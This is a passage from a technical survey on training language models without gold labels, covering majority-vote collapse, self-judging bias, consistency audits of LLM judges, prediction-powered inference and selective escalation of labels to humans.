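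In 22 of the 25 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome usually depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was correct. In both corrected cases, that sample was mostly correct, even though the model's most likely answer had been wrong at first.

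Training on one problem can also change the answers to others. The team picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. Two other problems, which the model had initially answered wrongly, became right. However, these were the same two problems that training on them directly had corrected. The model's confidence already favored the correct answer on both, so almost any sharpening might have helped. The result shows that sharpening can spread between problems, but not how often this helps.

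### When the winning answer becomes fixed

If two answers start with similar probabilities, the theorem's first assumption may fail, since a few lucky votes can change their order. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often this happens. They trained models with majority votes on ten-option multiple-choice questions. Each answer is a single letter, so the model's probability for each option is easy to read. They treated a question as locked in once one letter reached 95% probability. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked-in questions later changed its answer.

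The simplest version of their theory gives each answer its own adjustable logit. If two answers lead the rest, the one that starts second wins with probability

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here ζ₀ is the initial gap between the two logits, η is the effective size of each update, σ̄ measures the random variation in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Making the updates a quarter as large doubles the fraction in brackets and lowers that probability to about 15%, because more votes contribute to the outcome before either answer has a decisive lead.

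In a simulation with eight samples per vote and a 30% chance of drawing the runner-up, the leading answer had stopped changing in nine out of ten runs long before the typical run settled on a single answer. The final answer was therefore usually determined while the model was still giving more than one answer.

In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update that makes option F less likely may also lower the probability of option B more than that of option D. If B and D are close, this can determine which ends up more likely. The simple formula ignores this effect, and it predicted actual training poorly. To fit the results, the team would have had to assume updates 12 to 40 times their actual size.

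The full method measures these side effects before training and then simulates the votes. In tests on two Qwen models and one Llama model, with 500 questions each, it was better than a logistic regression fitted to the results themselves at predicting whether the initial leader would win. The average squared error of its probabilities was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than the regression's across the unseen settings and the other models. It ranked the questions well, but its probabilities were overconfident for some models and underconfident for others.

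An upset can improve the result. For the smaller Qwen model, the runner-up was correct and the leader wrong on 113 of the 500 questions. A developer can't identify these questions without an answer key, but could use the predictions to find questions whose outcome is still open.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their test is narrow. They used single-letter answers and trained without a penalty or the limits on update size that are common in practice. Questions with three close answers need the full simulation. It is still unknown whether the same race decides answers that follow hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

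### Why more problems make collapse more likely

When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions at once, the answer that initially led won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when the questions didn't share parameters. Training on one question therefore affects which answer wins on another. This may explain why He and colleagues found that more training data made majority voting less stable.

They trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each:

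| Training problems | Times each problem appeared, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1 | Collapse |

Repeating the experiment with three random seeds confirmed the difference between the small sets and 512 problems. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 also stayed stable, and it improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024. This stability suits methods like *TTRL* that train directly on a small set of test questions.

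He and colleagues think training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The smaller divergence with 32 problems fits their explanation, but a factor of two seems too small to explain why that model keeps its accuracy while the one trained on 512 loses it.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. Consider *N* yes-or-no problems, where the log-odds of "yes" on problem *i* are

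$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The number *u*_i belongs to one problem. The number *v* affects all of them, like a general tendency to say "yes", and λ is the strength of that shared effect. With three samples per vote, the majority reward pushes a problem whose probability of "yes" is *p* by an average of *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). This is positive when *p* is above one half and negative below it. The log-odds then change at the rate

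$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where ⟨*F*⟩ is the average push over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem towards its own leading answer, but it gets weaker as *N* grows, because each problem receives a smaller share of the updates. The second term moves all problems the same way and doesn't get weaker.

If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", their pushes cancel and the second term is zero. If random votes then tip the whole set slightly towards "yes", the tilt grows as long as most probabilities lie between 21% and 79%, because the problems that lean "yes" push harder and those that lean "no" push less. Problems on which the model is already confident resist the tilt. With more problems, the model takes longer to become confident on each one, so the tilt has more time to grow and can eventually lead the model to give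 the same answer to every problem.

This leads to a critical number of problems, above which collapse becomes likely:

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\left[F^\star/F(a)\right]}$$

*F*\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096, and *a* is the initial log-odds of each problem's preferred answer. With λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for that answer, the formula gives about 510 problems, and Ding's simulations gave 536. The formula's result is close to the 512 at which Qwen collapsed, but nobody has measured λ for Qwen, so the match isn't evidence that the formula explains the collapse.

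In the simulations, the critical number depended strongly on starting confidence. Raising the initial probability from 62% to 75% increased the critical number from 536 to 8,740, and no run collapsed when the initial probability was above 79%. Changing the batch size 16-fold had much less effect, moving the critical number by a factor of about two.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick which half of six digits has the larger sum. One version, designed to cancel any parameter change that would push all answers the same way, never collapsed. Restoring a shared push made it collapse. This is good evidence that the shared push causes collapse in this network, since the two versions otherwise learned the same task with the same parameters.

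Collapse was harder to predict. Measurements of the network before training could be used to rank the runs by risk roughly correctly, but the yes-or-no predictions based on them were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. One network with almost no risk under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions were wrong partly because training changes how strongly the problems affect each other, and the theory assumes this stays fixed.

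An obvious remedy is to reward the policy for keeping its answers balanced over the whole batch, and this worked in the simulations. In the network, it stopped the model from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the digits. Ding didn't have the computing resources to test a pretrained language model and calls that test the most important next step.

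### How much of the early gain is learning

The accuracy gained before collapse could come from better reasoning or from more consistent formatting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *No Free Lunch* for self-certainty, token entropy and mean log-probability. They trained several base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on 7,500 maths problems.

Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, which at 128 problems per step is only a third of one pass through the data. It then declined, in some cases to below where it started. Some runs ended with extremely large gradients and a sudden drop in answer length. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and improved throughout.

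The team separated wrong answers from answers in the wrong format and found that most of the early gain came from following instructions better. Reasoning improved only slightly, then got worse after step 20. They also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a justification in reasoning. These words became rarer during training, since the model is usually uncertain just before them and a reward for certainty discourages them. This may partly explain the decline in reasoning, although the words could also have become rarer because answers got shorter or more repetitive.

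If the early gain comes mostly from following instructions better, a model that already follows them well should gain little. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models improved little or got worse. They also averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, and trained the resulting models with self-certainty. They attribute the difference between base and instruction-tuned models to entropy, since base models spread their probability more widely and have more to gain from concentrating it.

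He and colleagues found that base models, despite their higher entropy, collapse sooner than fine-tuned versions. This need not conflict with the result above, because the two studies measure different things. A base model can gain more in the first few steps because its formatting is poor, and still break down earlier. The results of Prabhudesai and colleagues and of *TTRL* also suggest that better formatting and fewer unfinished answers account for part of the early gain.

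A model can improve even when nearly all its training labels are wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of 64 votes, then trained the model on them with the majority reward. One or two of the 32 labels were correct at the start, and none were after 100 steps. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. These gains can't have come from correct labels, so training must have brought out something the model could already do, such as finishing its solutions in the expected format.

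*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen models improved even when their rewards were random. In the Intuitor experiments, however, random rewards severely damaged one Qwen model. Anyone testing a new label-free reward should therefore train a copy with random rewards for comparison, because an improvement over the starting model doesn't show that the model's own labels helped.

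Many of these findings come from one model family, Qwen. For the failure patterns, the 25 single problems and the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues used only Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and all the base models that Zhang and colleagues trained were Qwen models. But Llama models also collapsed when trained on majority votes, and Hwang and colleagues' predictions worked for a Llama model too. Thresholds such as 20 steps or 512 problems may well differ for other models.

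### Using collapse to compare models

He et al. found large differences in how long models train on the majority reward before collapsing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout the run. A fine-tuned Llama model improved at first, then collapsed later than its base version.

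They suggest using the model collapse step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority rewards agree with the true ones, to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning with gold answers. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on gold answers. The collapse step predicted this gain better than pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and training all seven on gold answers took 5.6 times as many tokens as the whole test.

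The correlation comes from only seven models, and differences between model families could account for much of it. He and colleagues define the measure by comparing each reward with the true one, although they state that it needs no gold answers. A developer would therefore need answers to at least a sample of the training problems, or some other sign of collapse.

### When the judge changes with the policy

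He and colleagues exclude general self-judging, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, from their analysis. The theorem doesn't apply to it directly, because a judge reads the answers and can in principle reject the most common one. In their Countdown experiment, where the model checked its own arithmetic, the verdicts got worse for a while and then recovered, whereas voting has no comparable way to recover once every sample agrees.

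But repeated rounds of self-judging carry a different risk. The same parameters write and score the answers, so training the model to write answers that it scores highly also changes how it scores them. Its scoring can improve, as it did over the two rounds that Yuan and colleagues ran, but nothing guarantees this.

A small bias can grow quickly over several rounds. Suppose half of a policy's answers are long, and the judge picks the long one in 60% of pairs that differ only in length. This corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by *e* to the power 0.41/0.2, or about 7.6, so 88% of its answers are long. If the next round starts from this policy and uses it as the new reference, the share rises to 98%, even if the judge's bias stays the same. Training may also make long answers more familiar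 to the judge, which would strengthen the bias.

The simplest precaution is to score answers with a frozen copy of the original model, as Lee and colleagues did for helpful dialogue. This keeps the judge's bias from growing but doesn't remove it. In the example, the share of long answers would still reach 98% after two rounds. It would stay at 88% if the developer also kept the original model as the reference. A frozen judge also doesn't get better at solving problems, so it may miss a larger share of the policy's mistakes as the policy improves.

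Consistency regularization lets the judge change but relies less on its verdicts when they are unstable. *CREAM* (2024) applies this to self-rewarding training by comparing how the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers. The more the rankings differ, the weaker the labels. For example, if the two models put 80% of pairs in the same order, a developer could replace each hard label with a soft label of 0.8, which limits how far training widens the gap between the rewards for the two answers in a pair.

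This should reduce the damage from labels that flip between rounds, since many of those labels are probably close calls. It can't detect a preference that both versions share. In the example with long answers, the two versions would agree on most pairs, so the biased labels would look reliable.

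## Checking labels without an answer key

Without gold labels, a developer can run checks that prove some labels are wrong, but a set of labels can pass all of these checks and still be mostly wrong.

### What cheap checks can refute

Swapping the order of the two answers gives a lower limit on a judge's error rate. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and the verdict changes on 20% of pairs after the swap. One of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, so the judge errs in at least 10% of its calls. The same arithmetic applies to rewording the question. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, a different prompt template changed 32.9% of verdicts, so at least 16% of the verdicts across the two templates were wrong.

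If three answers have a true order, a cycle among their preference labels contains at least one wrong label. Verdict probabilities allow a stricter test, because under the Bradley-Terry model log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, A should beat C with probability 0.84. If the judge gives 0.6 instead, its verdicts don't form a cycle, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three probabilities.

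A labeller that always prefers the shorter answer can pass all of these tests. It would fail a test with planted errors, in which the developer copies an answer, changes one number in the working and has the labeller compare the copy with the original. The labeller should prefer the original unless that step was already wrong. Both versions have the same length, so one that judges by length would do no better than chance.

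A developer can also alter responses in ways that should not affect the label, such as making the tone more confident. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs altered to trigger 12 kinds of bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a susceptibility score of 66% for length and 35% overall. Stronger judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several biases.

Passing a test with planted errors is better evidence than passing a consistency test, but it is still limited. A judge that finds 45 of 50 planted errors may miss many natural ones, because a random error is usually easier to notice than one the judge would make itself.

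### A worked consistency audit

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's stated preferences fit any single set of values. They gave six models short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room. They then asked for the most this person would pay for an item, and for how much the price of offer B would have to change to make the person indifferent between offers A and B.

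The answers to the two questions should match. Suppose flight A costs 300 dollars and the person would pay up to 400, while flight B costs 350 and the person would pay up to 500. A is 100 dollars below the person's limit and B is 150 below, so the person should prefer B until its price rises by 50 dollars. If the model answers the direct question with "20 dollars less", that answer favours A instead.

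The audit used 300 questions with 15 calls each, or 4,500 calls per model. It compared direct answers with the difference between two single-item answers in 48 cases. In another 96 cases, it compared the direct answer for A and B with the sum of two steps, from A to a third offer and from there to B. The table counts the cases in which the two estimates differed significantly, and those in which they clearly favoured opposite offers:

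| Model | Direct against two steps (of 96) | Opposite choice | Direct against single items (of 48) | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 | 4 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 1 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 0 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 2 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Chance alone would produce about 5 significant differences in 96 cases and 2 in 48. All the models exceeded this on the single-item comparison, and all but Qwen clearly exceeded it on the two-step one. Opposite choices were much rarer, so the contradictions are less of a problem than their number suggests for a developer who needs only hard labels.

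Ford and colleagues also found the set of values that best fit each model's answers. On hotels, Qwen's remaining error was the largest of the six models, at 45% of the typical price, so its low contradiction counts don't make it the most consistent model. Its answers probably varied more from call to call, which makes any given contradiction harder to detect. An audit should therefore report the size of the contradictions as well as their number.

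The study didn't test pairs of model answers, but the same design can be used on them. TrustJudge compared a judge's separate scores with its direct comparisons, and a developer could add chains of comparisons. A judge might pass these checks and still give scores that don't match what any person prefers.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With three judges and strong assumptions, a developer can estimate each judge's accuracy without a single gold label. Suppose judge *i* picks the better answer with probability *a*_i, whichever answer that is, and the judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

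$$c_{ij}=a_ia_j+(1-a_i)(1-a_j),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 2c_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Let *e*_i = 2*a*_i − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, judges 1 and 3 on 70%, and judges 2 and 3 on 65%, then *e*₁*e*₂ = 0.48, *e*₁*e*₃ = 0.40 and *e*₂*e*₃ = 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

$$e_1^2=\frac{0.48\times0.40}{0.30}=0.64$$

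So *e*₁ is 0.8, and dividing the first two products by it gives 0.6 for *e*₂ and 0.5 for *e*₃. The accuracies are 90%, 80% and 75%.

The equations have a second solution, with all three signs reversed and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25%, so the developer has to assume the judges are better than chance. The estimates are also sensitive to sampling error. If the lowest agreement rate were 63% instead of 65%, the estimated accuracy of judge 1 would rise from 90% to 93%.

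Shared errors are a bigger problem, because two judges that make the same mistake count as agreeing. In the earlier example, where three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, any two agree on 80.8% of pairs. The formula turns this into an estimated accuracy of 89%, which is 9 points too high, and it would give three copies of one bad judge an estimated accuracy of 100%.

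Three judges' agreement rates are just enough to determine their three accuracies, so they can't also test the assumption that the judges err independently. A fourth judge makes a test possible. If the errors are independent, *e*₁₂*e*₃₄, *e*₁₃*e*₂₄ and *e*₁₄*e*₂₃ should be equal, where *e*_ij = 2*c*_ij − 1 and *c*_ij is the rate at which judges *i* and *j* agree. This test would detect two judges whose errors are unusually closely related, but it would miss an error that all four share equally, because that raises every agreement rate by the same amount.

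*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a developer can rank models by judges' scores of their answers without assuming independence. If the scores have only two levels, such as right and wrong, the developer can recover the ranking even from a weak judge, provided that it errs at the same rates for every model and does not tend to reverse its labels. If such a judge approves 70% of one model's answers and 60% of another's, the first model is better, but the developer can't tell how accurate either model is because the judge might be strict or lenient.

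With three or more score levels, it can be impossible to recover even the models' ranking, however much data there is. Suppose a judge gives model X scores of 1, 2 and 3 on 20%, 50% and 30% of its answers, and gives model Y the same scores on 30%, 30% and 40%. If the judge's only fault is to give a 2 to 30% of the answers that deserve a 3, Y is better, with a true mean score of 2.27 to X's 2.23. If its only fault is to give a 2 to 30% of the answers that deserve a 1, X is better, with 2.01 to Y's 1.97. Both cases fit the judge's scores, so Vossler and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under different assumptions about the judge to see whether the ranking holds.

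### What 200 expert labels buy

A small gold sample avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen pairs, and the judge's label matches theirs on 160. The estimated accuracy is 80%, and the 95% interval is

$$0.80\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}}$$

or about 74% to 86%. This is enough to tell a useful judge from a poor one, but not to tell 80% from 82%. Halving the width of the interval takes 800 labels. To compare two judges, the experts need to look only at pairs on which the judges disagree, since the others can't separate them.

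The same 200 labels can expose a bias. Suppose the longer answer was better in 100 of the pairs, and the judge got 95 of those right but only 65 of the other 100. It still got 160 right overall, but it clearly favours longer answers.

The sample should come from the pairs left after filtering, because the policy will train on those, and its labels have to come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of the 54 items in the reference set, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore partly measure agreement with a model.

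### Correcting a judge's average

A gold sample can also correct an estimate that rests on many more judge labels. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new policy's answers beat the old one's. The judge favours the new policy on 62% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate random sample of 200, the judge favours it on 64% and experts on 55%, so the judge is too generous by 9 points. Subtracting this from 62% gives 53%. The method is known as prediction-powered inference:

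$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

Here *s̃* is the judge's verdict (1 if the new policy wins), *s* is the expert's, *N* is the number of pairs that only the judge labels and *n* is the size of the gold sample. The result is right on average, however biased the judge is.

The gain in precision is modest. If the judge and the experts disagree on 40 of the 200 pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 6.1 points, compared with 6.9 for the expert labels alone. Giving the judge the best possible weight brings the estimate to 54% and the margin to 5.6 points. Reaching that margin without a judge would have taken about 310 expert labels, so the 10,000 judge labels added as much precision as about 110 more expert labels. The correction applies only to the average and can't be used to identify which of the 10,000 labels are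 wrong.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no unbiased method that adds judge labels to *n* gold labels can be more precise than *n*/(1 − ρ²) gold labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, ρ² is at most 0.5, so even unlimited judge labels can at most halve the number of gold labels needed.

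For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades those answers with 90% accuracy. In the best case, the judge rejects all the wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, ρ² is 0.44, and each gold label is worth 1.8 gold labels used without the judge. If the judge's errors are split evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, each gold label is worth only 1.25.

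The theorem assumes that both scores are binary, the gold sample is uniformly random and the estimate is unbiased. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give probabilities, though only for prediction-powered inference. They also showed that the limit rises when the judge is better than the model, from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes. The limit can therefore be higher on tasks where checking is much easier than answering.

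In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, binary verdicts stayed below the factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities instead helped a little, and with them Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded a factor of two when it judged Llama 3 70B.

The same paper shows why a high agreement rate isn't enough. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can still overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. It can even rank models backwards. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them correctly answer every question the judge gets right. They differ only in how many of the judge's mistakes they avoid. The judge marks those correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

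Later work tries to make the judge more useful by adding assumptions or choosing questions better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of false approval and false rejection in its estimate. This adds information that Dorner and colleagues didn't assume, but the estimate will be wrong if the assumed rates are wrong.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) looked for the top few items in a ranking with a limited number of comparisons. Modelling the judge's bias raised the share of top items found from 50% to 61%. Also choosing the most informative comparisons, instead of sampling them uniformly, raised it to 82%.

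### Keeping some labels and sending the rest to people

A developer who can't trust every label may be able to trust those with the highest confidence. SCOPE keeps only these labels, an approach called abstention. Escalation sends the remaining pairs to a stronger judge or to people.

*Trust or Escalate*, by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), sets the threshold with a statistical guarantee, using a calibration set of pairs with human labels. The developer starts with a very high threshold, counts how often the judge disagrees with people above it, and computes an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. The developer then lowers the threshold step by step as long as this limit stays within the target. With 20 disagreements in 200 pairs, the 90% upper limit is about 13%, which meets a target of 15%. With 2 in 20, the observed rate is the same but the limit is about 24%, so the developer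 can't lower the threshold that far.

The guarantee is that, with 90% probability, the judge agrees with people on at least 85% of the pairs it keeps. It holds only if new pairs resemble the calibration set, as with SCOPE, and disagreement becomes rarer as confidence rises.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that the second condition can fail. The original method measures confidence with simulated annotators. It shows the judge five labelled examples from each of five people and averages the resulting probabilities. On some data, higher values of this confidence measure did not mean better agreement with people. The researchers therefore trained a small network to score pairs the judge labels correctly above those it gets wrong.

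They tested both versions on a chain of three judges, in which each passes its uncertain pairs to a stronger one. The table shows the percentage of pairs that received a label and the percentage of 1,000 random splits of the data in which agreement reached the 85% target.

| Dataset | Simulated annotators: labelled | Target met | Trained network: labelled | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1 | 90.8 | 38.4 | 94.8 |
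| Chatbot Arena | 51.8 | 90.2 | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| TL;DR summaries | 45.8 | 73.6 | 47.6 | 79.2 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | 31.0 | 46.9 | 36.9 | 51.6 |

The trained network did better on all four datasets, but on the last two it fell well short of the promised 90%. With a weaker chain of judges, it fell short on all four. Random variation in the test data may explain part of the shortfall, but it could hardly explain a rate as low as 52%. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on how often their network ranks pairs in the wrong order. This bound makes the second condition more plausible but doesn't ensure it.

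The network also needs about 3,000 training examples per dataset. To produce its input, the judge must run on each pair with every non-empty subset of each simulated person's examples, which takes 155 calls per pair for five people with five examples each. Even then, more than 60% of the AlpacaEval pairs were left for people to label or for the developer to discard.

A simpler alternative is to trust the judge's confidence without checking it and keep every label with confidence above 0.85. With GPT-4 as the judge, this never reached the target on AlpacaEval or HH-RLHF. Dorner and colleagues point out that abstention can also distort comparisons between models if the judge abstains more often on one model's answers than on another's.

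A developer can give uncertain pairs less weight instead of discarding them. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that shrinks as uncertainty about the reasoning in the two answers grows, but never reaches zero. The method beat ordinary DPO in both human and model evaluations. It also added a reward for well-structured reasoning, so the weights may explain only part of the improvement.

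### Buying labels where they matter most

Escalation usually sends people the pairs the judge is least certain about. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which questions are worth a gold answer when the other labels come from majority votes. They first trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, leaving out every question whose majority answer was wrong. Training remained stable, but it collapsed when those questions were included. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore seem to be the main cause of collapse in this setting. The researchers needed the answer key to find the wrong labels, so this filtering is not yet a method for training without one.

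The value of a gold answer depends on how much it would change the update. The team measures this by computing the GRPO score of each sampled answer twice, once with the majority label and once with the gold label, and taking the distance between the two lists of scores. In the running example, the distance is 0 if the majority answer, 42, is correct, 5.3 if 40 is correct, and 4.9 if 36 is correct. If the correct answer is 38, which no sample reached, the distance is only 2.8, because the gold label cancels a harmful update but there is no correct sample to reward.

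The developer can't compute this distance before buying the gold answer, so the method, CARE, predicts it. A small classifier first estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the model's activations, the spread of the votes and the lengths of the answers. If the majority answer looks reliable, the question keeps it as its label. A second classifier predicts the distance for the remaining questions. The developer buys gold answers for those with the largest predicted distances and drops the others. Each purchase provides new training data for the classifiers.

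With a budget for 20% of the questions, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was as follows, in percent:

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, plus gold answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with gold answers for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Gold answers for all questions | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

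Getting gold answers for a random 20% of questions barely helped, because the wrong majority labels on the other 80% stayed in the training data. Training on those gold answers alone worked better than mixing them with majority labels. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from dropping doubtful questions, as well as from choosing well which questions get gold answers. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting kept the majority label on only a quarter of the questions and dropped more than half.

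Labelling a fifth of the roughly 17,000 training problems still takes about 3,400 gold answers per pass through the data. The method's target is also the best model reached at any point during training, and a developer needs further gold labels to identify that model. These were maths problems with known answers, so the labels could be looked up. If experts had to supply them, they would take time and would sometimes be wrong.

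### When experts can't judge either

An unsolved research question may have no gold labels, but a developer can still break an answer into checkable parts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach their verdicts through explicit checks, such as rerunning a calculation, executing a program or looking up a cited source. One failed check can refute an answer that no expert could have assessed as a whole. If every check succeeds, the answer may still be wrong in a part that nobody could check.

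A developer can also measure a judge on similar questions with known answers, as Nie and colleagues did for *UQ*, and assume it is about as accurate on the unsolved ones. But solved questions may be easier, so a judge with 80% accuracy on them may do much worse on the unsolved ones. Sorting the solved questions by difficulty helps show whether this is likely. If accuracy falls from 90% on the easiest third to 70% on the hardest, 80% is probably too high an estimate for questions that are harder still.

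Some gold labels become available later, when a forecast resolves, an experiment gives a result, or someone finds a proof. A developer who has stored the judge's verdicts with their probabilities can then score them. The questions that resolve first may not be typical of the rest, but the judge can't have learned their answers in training.
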